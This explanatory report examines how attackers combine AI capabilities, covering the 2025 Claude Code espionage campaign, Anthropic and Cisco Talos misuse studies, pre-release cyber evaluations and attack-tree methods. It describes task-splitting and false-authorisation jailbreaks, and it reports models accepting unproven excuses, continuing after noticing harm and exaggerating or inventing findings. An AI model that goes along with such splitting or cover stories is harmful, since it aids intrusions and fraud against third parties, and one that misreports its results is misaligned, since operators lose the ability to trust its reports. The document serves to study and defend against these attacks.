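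Zhao and colleagues add that the tests should include models from different families and the processing that images commonly undergo once published. A developer who tests a protection only against the model used to design it may report near-perfect results for a picture that another editing model can already alter. Passing the broader tests is only a minimum requirement, because a published picture also has to withstand models that don't exist yet.

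## What records of real misuse show about combining tools

Researchers have shown that people could do harm by combining ordinary capabilities. Finding out whether attackers actually do this requires records of misuse, most of which are privately held. AI companies can examine the accounts they ban, and security firms sometimes recover logs that attackers leave behind. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November.

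### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group relied on open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and wrote little malware of its own. Most of its development work went into connecting these programs.

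The group's scaffold divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The scaffold kept track of the attack and collected the results, so each instance could do its task without information about the overall purpose. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that these people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign, while the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

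The operators also lied, claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be using Claude for defensive tests. Without that story, many of the tasks would have been hard to pass off as routine, since trying stolen passwords on a company's systems is a crime unless the company has authorized it. The campaign therefore combined a composed attack with a jailbreak, and Anthropic's account doesn't show whether either would have worked alone. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

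Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outside researchers doubted

Many security practitioners objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account, as The Stack reports in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and named none of the open-source tools, so defenders could not search their own networks for the same activity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. CyberScoop reports that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticised the lack of transparency and said existing tools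 could do what Anthropic described.

Others questioned how much the AI had done on its own. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many of the details plausible, including the division of tasks, but thinks the account probably overstates the AI's autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen describes a "hybrid model" in which people directed an AI that coordinated the work, and says ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks themselves trivial but finds it worrying that the AI largely orchestrated them.

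Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests. These measures favour software because it can send thousands of requests for every human decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving the approval the attack needed to go ahead. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

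Wilkes and Mitrokotsa disagree about how much of the attack the AI ran and how much its operators ran, but neither suggests that it needed an extraordinary tool. Their dispute over autonomy therefore has limited bearing on what the case shows about combining tools.

### The ATT&CK study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

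Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and almost as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

The median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years earlier, using that many might have indicated a well-resourced operation. The espionage campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Yet the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues conclude that it differed in how the attackers used an agent to chain the techniques together.

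They also checked how well several other characteristics predicted risk:

| Characteristic | Relation to risk |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques | Weak correlation with the score (*r* = 0.27) |
| Attacker's technical skill | Weak correlation with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28) |
| Chat, programming interface or coding agent | No statistically distinguishable difference |
| Use of Claude for lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

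A correlation of 0.27 means that the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

### How Anthropic scores risk

The AI Risk Enablement Score adds up three components: how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and how serious the consequences were or could have been. Anthropic draws on its own classifiers and on public and internal intelligence about attackers.

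Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing one component fails. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts deserve attention. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent has used Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. With each component scored out of ten, the account might get 8, 8 and 0. Multiplying these scores gives zero and would hide the case, while adding them gives 16 out of 30 and keeps it visible.

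The result measures how concerned a defender should be, not the damage an attacker did or the probability that an attack will work.

### Does orchestration explain the top score?

The weak correlation shows that counting techniques is a poor way to find the most worrying accounts, but it doesn't show that combinations matter more than individual techniques. The count doesn't reflect whether the techniques were connected, so someone who asked for help with thirty unrelated jobs would get the same count as someone who joined thirty steps into one intrusion. The capability closure model gives a reason to expect a weak correlation, because a small set of capabilities can contain a minimal unsafe set that a larger, harmless set lacks.

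The evidence that orchestration made the difference comes mainly from the espionage campaign. ATT&CK had no entries for autonomous orchestration at the time, so Guru and colleagues could not use the mapping to count it in the other accounts and compare scores. The campaign also had a state sponsor, confirmed victims in government and critical infrastructure, and a model that carried out much of the operation. Those facts bear directly on the three components of the score and might have produced a very high total however the attackers had combined their tools.

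Guru and colleagues guarded against a similar problem with technical skill, which is part of the score. When they removed technical skill from the score, the six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order. A comparable test for orchestration would need a separate measure of orchestration.

The best predictor they found was a single technique, lateral movement. Accounts that used Claude for it scored 10.5 points higher on average than those that did not, and no other technique had nearly as large a difference. This counts against the idea that individual techniques reveal little. However, an attacker has to be inside a network before moving around it, so lateral movement may also indicate that earlier steps had worked. Lateral movement also leaves a lot unexplained, because these accounts still averaged more than 40 points below the campaign's score.

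The choice of accounts also limits the study. It includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, and from those Guru and colleagues selected the ones with enough detail to map. Attackers whose requests all looked ordinary would be the hardest to catch and describe, so the sample probably contains too few composed attacks. Attackers who spread their work over several accounts, or used another company's model for some of it, may also appear to have used fewer techniques than they did. Because the sample leaves out users Anthropic did not ban, the correlation could be stronger among users as a whole.

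The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose over the year, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

### Divided tasks in Anthropic's later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can show that attackers divide tasks, but not how often they do so.

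An Iranian attacker used free accounts in 16 organisations to build surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the attacker split the job into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. DecompBench found the same pattern in its simulated company. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, so we don't know how far refusals fell in the real case.

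A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles also split its software work across sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent, and it concealed what the software was for. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. Anyone could have recognised the purpose from one of those briefings alone, so an attack made up mostly of ordinary requests may still include one that reveals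 its purpose.

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote their messages, a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the scheme for making money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued.

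This case fits the idea of a composed attack better than the espionage campaign, because writing a friendly message or creating a profile picture needs no false claim of authority. It also shows why a provider may need help from others, since other AI companies' models had done different parts of the work. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies.

### Familiar attacks at lower cost

The attackers in the September report's cyber operations used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other methods that defenders already knew, and none of the operations depended on a completely new technique. Anthropic argues that AI now lets one person delegate work that used to require a team. A single French-speaking activist, using stolen access keys to run Claude, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them.

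The same report complicates the conclusion of the June study. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. An attack can therefore be very harmful without an AI orchestrator. It may still require combining steps, but a person can do that, as intruders who live off the land have long done. Automation mainly lets an attacker repeat the process faster and against more victims.

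### When a false claim of permission is enough

Anthropic can report only misuse that it noticed. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, examines attackers' own prompt logs from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

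Cisco Talos found that attackers split risky work across sessions and files, and that this was effective. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, an attack framework that divided campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The framework's operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

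But attackers often didn't need to split tasks. Talos saw no sophisticated tricks for disguising requests, and simply claiming to have permission was usually enough. Some attackers said they owned the equipment, and others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty. The news report *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) gives task splitting more prominence than Talos did by putting it in the headline.

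One operator planned to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan close to phishing, but withdrew the objection after the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his own website. A monitor that pieces together divided tasks would do little about this kind of failure, because the purpose was already visible and the model accepted a false excuse for it.

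Some refusals held. Models declined to test companies' systems without proof of authorisation, and one refused to build a fake form for stealing passwords. But another model supplied the basic functions of a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic before it began to resist the operator who was building it. When a model refused to help another attacker, he or she switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

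Talos calls its collection of logs significant but doesn't give its size, so readers can't turn "most of the time" into a rate. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them. Attackers who hide their intentions from a model more carefully may also protect their records more carefully, so the study may underestimate how common splitting is.

### How much skill still matters

Talos concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Novices produced tools that technically worked but had limited functions, and they didn't know how to improve them, while experts built far more capable systems.

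The bulk-email operator falls between the two. He understood the email business but had limited programming skills, so he left most of the engineering to the AI. The system included every major component he needed, but the signatures that prove an email is authentic failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit his messages. The AI spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

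Anthropic puts more weight on what unskilled people can now do. Its September report says that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the June study found only a weak link between technical skill and the rest of the risk score. Both companies may be right, because they measured different things. Talos judged the quality of what attackers built. Anthropic's score rises with the model's contribution, which may be greatest when the attacker knows least. Neither company compared these attackers with similar people working without AI, so their records can't show how much of the result was due to AI.

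## What safety evaluations test and what they leave out

Before releasing a model, developers try to find out how much it could help an attacker. They give it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and record how well it does. The result usually describes one model with one set of tools, on one set of tasks, at one date, and an attacker can change any of these.

### What a pre-release test measures

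The usual test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise borrowed from human competitions. The model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text to prove that it got in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a graded set of these challenges. CyberScoop reports that no language model could solve any expert-level challenge before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since solved 73% of them.

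Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, scores each skill separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), the two models scored 52% and 51%.

Scores like these show which skills a model has, but not whether anyone can combine them into an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an intruder has to find a weakness and then build something that exploits it. The fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered mostly measure the ability to build exploits. The tests also go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

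### What the frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities the company considers most dangerous and what it will do as its models approach them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. All three companies have signed it.

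The table compares the Code with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Document | Tools and scaffolds in tests | When the developer must look again |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code (July 2025) | Match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, and the tools people are likely to use with it | When a change, such as access to new tools, undermines the earlier assessment; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
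| OpenAI (April 2025) | Use the best scaffolds available, on a version of the model that rarely refuses | For new frontier models, and for new agents or changes in access that make a large enough difference |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Add suitable scaffolds, so that tests cover the systems people are likely to build | Regularly, for its most powerful models |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No specific rule in its requirements for risk reports | In a risk report every three to six months, and in a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |

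None of the four calls for testing a model together with a competitor's. The EU Code comes closest, since it lists interactions with other AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with competitors' models, but only if the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small. That comparison can show whether an attacker could use a rival model instead of Anthropic's, but not what an attacker could do with both.

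This gap is surprising because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 on the ground that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic applied this reasoning to commitments, concluding that one company can't keep total risk low by holding back alone, but the same reasoning applies to testing.

### What the companies report doing

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Less than four weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. OpenAI said that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore counts tools as part of what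 it measures. Outsiders can't easily judge whether its testers' tools were as good as an attacker's because, as the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes, the framework doesn't describe the tests in detail.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considers the original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

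Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for hacking, an early warning set below the level Google's framework treats as dangerous. The table of capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for hacking, although the company's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anthropic says the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that other rules deal with the rest.

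### How much a scaffold changes the result

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the consulting firm's test of American and Chinese models on a live network. Each model had its own machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's logs rather than the models' own reports. This was a sensible precaution because Claude often exaggerated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign. Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete the intrusion.

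Booz Allen then gave a model ranked fifteenth an attack harness, its term for a scaffold that connects a model to hacking tools, and the model matched the leader. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, identifies the model as a Claude Sonnet model that had scored 13 alone. The harness helped the model keep to its task, recover from failures and link single actions into a longer attack, but it didn't make the model cleverer. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the unit of risk is the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy.

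This comparison tested one harness on one model, and Booz Allen, which sells security services to the US government, has an interest in the threat looking urgent. Mythos was tested without a harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much better it would have done with the same help. Still, a 67-point gap that disappears when someone adds software is too large for a developer to ignore. A company that had cleared the weaker model because it scored 13 would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

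Attackers can also improve an agent cheaply. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes Princeton University research on how far an attacker could raise an agent's success rate on a public set of hacking challenges without using a better model. The team tried five approaches, including giving the agent more attempts or longer runs and letting it learn from its earlier results. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, raised the success rate by more than 40%. That increase is relative to the starting rate, so an agent that first solved 50 of 100 challenges would then solve more than 70.

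Extra attempts help because a hacking challenge makes success obvious. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably record a failure. The 64% figure assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the chance of success on later ones. On a real network, a failed attempt may trigger an alarm or lock an account, and the Princeton team found that results differed considerably between settings where the effects of earlier actions persist and settings that reset. Wei therefore recommends assessing the two separately and reporting performance at several budgets instead of a single score.

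### Marginal risk

A model's danger also depends on what else an attacker could use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. They ask evaluators to state the threat, describe existing risks and defences, show what the new model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. Most of the earlier studies of open-weight models they reviewed had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence couldn't establish how much risk the models added.

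Brown and colleagues measure uplift, a narrow version of marginal risk, by subtracting the weak model's success rate from the attacker's. Uplift depends on the baseline, so new products can raise or lower it. An attacker gains less from the guarded model if a free model appears that does the same job, and more if a model appears that does the missing part of the job. In the flawed-code tests by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus added 39 percentage points to one weak partner's success rate and six to another's. Marginal risk therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and a developer's estimate can become wrong even if its own model doesn't change.

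Comparing each new model only with the best one already available can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each release raises an attacker's success rate by five percentage points, ten releases take it from 10% to 60%, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI judges one of its framework's thresholds against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic mentions in its policy a world with only the best AI models of 2023. However, a fixed baseline is less useful for judging whether withholding a particular model would still make a difference.

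Anthropic partly addresses the problem through its approval process. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must join the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy in approving the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

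### Later releases

Evaluators' conclusions can become outdated within weeks. Booz Allen (2026) updated its index on 9 September, a week after publishing it, and has since expanded it from 18 models to 30. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to publishing findings with each frontier release, which keeps them current only for OpenAI's own models.

Anthropic's two triggers for an extra analysis likewise concern only its own models. If another company released a scaffold that made last year's Claude much better at intrusions, the policy would not require an immediate new analysis, although the next scheduled risk report could cover it. The EU Code is broader because a material change in a model's tools or uses can require an update even if the model stays the same. The developer still has to notice the change, and although it can see which tools customers connect to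 its own service, it can't see what people attach to a downloaded copy of a model.

### The sum of permitted answers

Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of test can't detect a decomposition attack. Agents in DecompBench, the simulated-company benchmark, refused tasks given to them whole but completed many of the same tasks when they were split into pieces.

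An evaluator who wants to know what individually harmless answers add up to has to score what the attacker ends up with. This takes more work than counting refusals, since someone has to split the tasks, combine the results and check that they work. The evaluator also has to decide what period to cover. Ten answers given in one afternoon are easy to add up, but an attacker may spread them over months and several accounts. OpenAI has begun to address some of this. It says its safeguards now handle context from several conversations better, and its monitors look at more context for accounts it considers high-risk. A refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure how well these changes work.

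### Looking for costly steps

If testing every combination is impractical, an evaluator can start from complete attacks and ask which parts hold attackers back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They examined more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyber incidents, collected by Google's threat intelligence group, and derived seven typical attack chains, each a series of phases that takes an intruder from studying a target to achieving their aim.

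For each chain, they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that require the most time, money or expertise, and asked where AI might reduce those demands. They then chose tests for those phases, because AI help there can save an attacker the most time. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 80 of them on one phase. A model that does all the other work instantly saves the attacker 20 hours, while one that halves the long phase saves 40. A test that gave every phase equal weight would wrongly rank the first model higher.

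The framework also helps defenders focus on the parts of an attack that are about to become easier. Its weakness is that it starts from known attacks. It treats a phase as a bottleneck because past intruders found it difficult, but records of their attacks can't be used to find a new way around it.

### Running the whole attack

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out an entire intrusion, so evaluators don't have to choose the important phases in advance. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version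 also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure precisely how much the model improved. But in a long chain, a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. An evaluator testing single steps would see a gain of about two percentage points and could easily dismiss it as noise, even though the chance of completing the attack had doubled. Real agents can retry a step, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

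AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only an objective and that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

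*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was run 12 times. The five hours in the headline can't be the typical time, given the median. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be alarming for an attack at this price.

AISI lists many reasons not to read the result as a forecast. It had switched off the models' safeguards to measure ability. No security staff watched the network or responded to the intrusion, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services. The test may also have understated what the models can do, because AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved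 the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which an estimate of marginal risk would need.

### The case that capability tests overstate danger

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad it would be. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. It doesn't measure whether attackers would choose to use the capability, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill, or helps them avoid defences.

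Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. Another monitoring group saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably wasn't what limited attackers, though they allow that adoption may just have been slow. Some scammers may prefer an obviously suspicious email, since it filters out everyone except the most gullible.

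This is a serious objection to much AI safety research, and evidence from 2026 partly supports it. The bulk-email operator in the logs Cisco Talos studied had an AI to do his engineering but still failed to get his messages authenticated or past Gmail's limits. Sanabria (2026) says in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers use AI for phishing, copying websites and some attack operations, but he sees no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws. He guesses that years-old flaws still work well enough.

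Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study shows how an evaluation can omit an important technique. They used 100 realistic questions to test models as assistants to attackers, and judged the risk moderate, partly because the answers were only moderately accurate. None of the questions concerned lateral movement, the technique most strongly associated with high risk scores in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts. They also concede that attackers may build better scaffolds than those in a benchmark. A capability test can therefore overstate danger if attackers don't want the skill it measures, or understate it if they have better tools than the tester.

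### When testing the bottleneck is enough

Testing a few bottlenecks takes much less work than testing every combination of capabilities, and the capability closure model gives the conditions under which it is sound. A step is a true bottleneck if it belongs to every minimal unsafe set for the harm in question, so no collection of capabilities that lacks the step can cause that harm. If the attacker also can't get the step from another model, a hired expert or a stolen tool, showing that the evaluated model doesn't supply it rules out every attack on the list.

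Many systems have no such step. The travel assistant had five minimal unsafe sets with no capability common to all of them, so no single test would have been enough. Adding a rule can also remove a bottleneck by creating a minimal unsafe set that doesn't include it. Something similar happened in Zero Energy. AISI intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines before reaching its protected services, but a fault in the range's router let them skip that stage. An evaluator who tested only the first stage and saw the models fail would have wrongly declared the network safe.

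Evasion looks like a bottleneck in Irregular's results. If an attack needed one success in each of the three skills, and the average scores were the chances of success, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 41% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra 52%. GPT-6 Astra already has perfect scores in the other two skills, so only better evasion could raise its total. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model solved Zero Energy every time, perhaps partly because nobody was watching that network. Poor evasion limits an attacker only where defenders would notice the intrusion, and CISA's red teams found that defenders on government networks rarely did.

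## How red teams can search combinations systematically

If no single step is a bottleneck, testers have to examine combinations of capabilities, and even a modest system has too many to test. The simulated company in DecompBench has 335 capabilities, which form 55,945 pairs, 6,209,895 sets of three and 515,421,285 sets of four. Those counts ignore order, and four steps can happen in 24 orders, so there are more than 12 billion sequences of four different capabilities.

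DecompBench's running times give a rough idea of how long a full search would take. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, testing one agent on all 253 split tasks takes about 36 hours. At that pace, one machine would need about 332 days to test every pair of capabilities, 101 years to test every set of three and more than 8,000 years to test every set of four. These figures are only illustrative, since a test of two capabilities should be quicker than a DecompBench task, which has six parts on average. The benchmark's tasks have to run one after another because they share the same simulated services, but a thousand copies of the simulated company, running in parallel, could test the sets of three in about 37 days. The sets of four would still take more than eight years.

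A tester who knows that an agent can edit a table and send a message still has to decide which table to edit, what to write in it and who should get the message. These choices create too many combinations to test, so red teams need a way to skip most of them. They can start from a particular harm, cover many small combinations in each test, or have people or models suggest likely attacks.

### Attack trees

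*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes how to work backward from an attacker's goal. The goal goes at the top of a diagram, with the ways of reaching it underneath. Each of those becomes a smaller goal with branches of its own. Schneier labels branches OR if they are alternatives and AND if the attacker must complete all of them. In his example, a thief can open a safe by cutting into it or by learning the combination, among other ways. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers.

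The analyst can assign a cost to each of the lowest branches and use those costs to work out the cost of reaching the goal. A set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a set of required steps costs the sum of all the steps. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

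The attack tree has to fit the threat model. Schneier says a defender worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, but one worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail.

### An office example

Suppose an office wants to keep Priya from finding out the date of her own surprise party. She has twelve permissions on the office's systems, which form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. Instead of checking them all, the organisers ask what would reveal the date, and they think of two ways:

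- opening the planning folder, which states the date
- seeing the room calendar and knowing the party's project code, because the calendar lists bookings by code

They then ask how Priya could learn the code. The budget sheet and the expenses report both match codes to project names. Priya can't open the planning folder, but her twelve permissions include the calendar, the budget sheet and the expenses report.

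The organisers have found two dangerous pairs without looking at Priya's other nine permissions. Hiding the booking on the calendar would break up both pairs, while hiding the budget sheet would break up only one, since she could still use the expenses report.

But a backward search can miss even an attack with a single step. For example, the organisers may have overlooked the list of expected visitors. If the caterer has arranged a delivery through reception and Priya can read that list, she could learn the date from it alone. Checking her permissions one at a time would have caught this. Schneier recommends giving the tree to other people to add to, possibly over several months, but admits that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

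### Attack graphs

Red teams used to draw such diagrams by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred points. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints a 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues, whose software automates the job. It produces an attack graph, which shows every sequence of listed steps that would take an intruder to a goal. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it, and effects, which may make further steps possible. The software works backward from the goal, so it never explores weaknesses unrelated to that goal.

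The paper's example is a small network with two target computers and four possible attack steps. One step is a remote login, which regular users perform every day. The intruder can use it after an earlier step has set one computer to accept logins from another without a password. The analysis showed that every attack in the model needed the same three steps, including the login, so blocking any one of them would stop all the attacks. A scanner that looks only for software flaws would not report an ordinary login.

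The software analysed this network in about five seconds. Sheyner and colleagues then added two computers, four steps and several new flaws. The software took two hours to produce the new graph, which had 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. The search took five minutes of that time, and constructing the graph took the rest.

A defender may want to know the smallest set of steps to block to stop an intruder. Sheyner and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They therefore offer a quick procedure for finding a set with no unnecessary steps, even if it isn't the smallest. The published procedure doesn't always do this, because it adds steps to a list until the intruder can no longer succeed. If it chooses an irrelevant step first and the decisive one second, it stops with both on the list. The intruder would still fail, but the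 defender would block one step unnecessarily.

### Searching a large network in seconds

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a faster tool. It takes in reports of known flaws, the settings of each computer, the firewall rules and a policy stating who may access what. It then works forward, using 24 general rules to derive everything an attacker could reach, and compares the result with the policy. This calculation is much the same as a capability closure, and the rules are written in Datalog, the language that Spera later applied to AI capabilities.

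MulVAL treats any access that the policy doesn't allow as a violation, so the defender can list permitted access without having to think of every harm in advance. This is practical for files on an office network, where administrators can say who should read what. It would be much harder for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer can't list everything customers may properly do with it.

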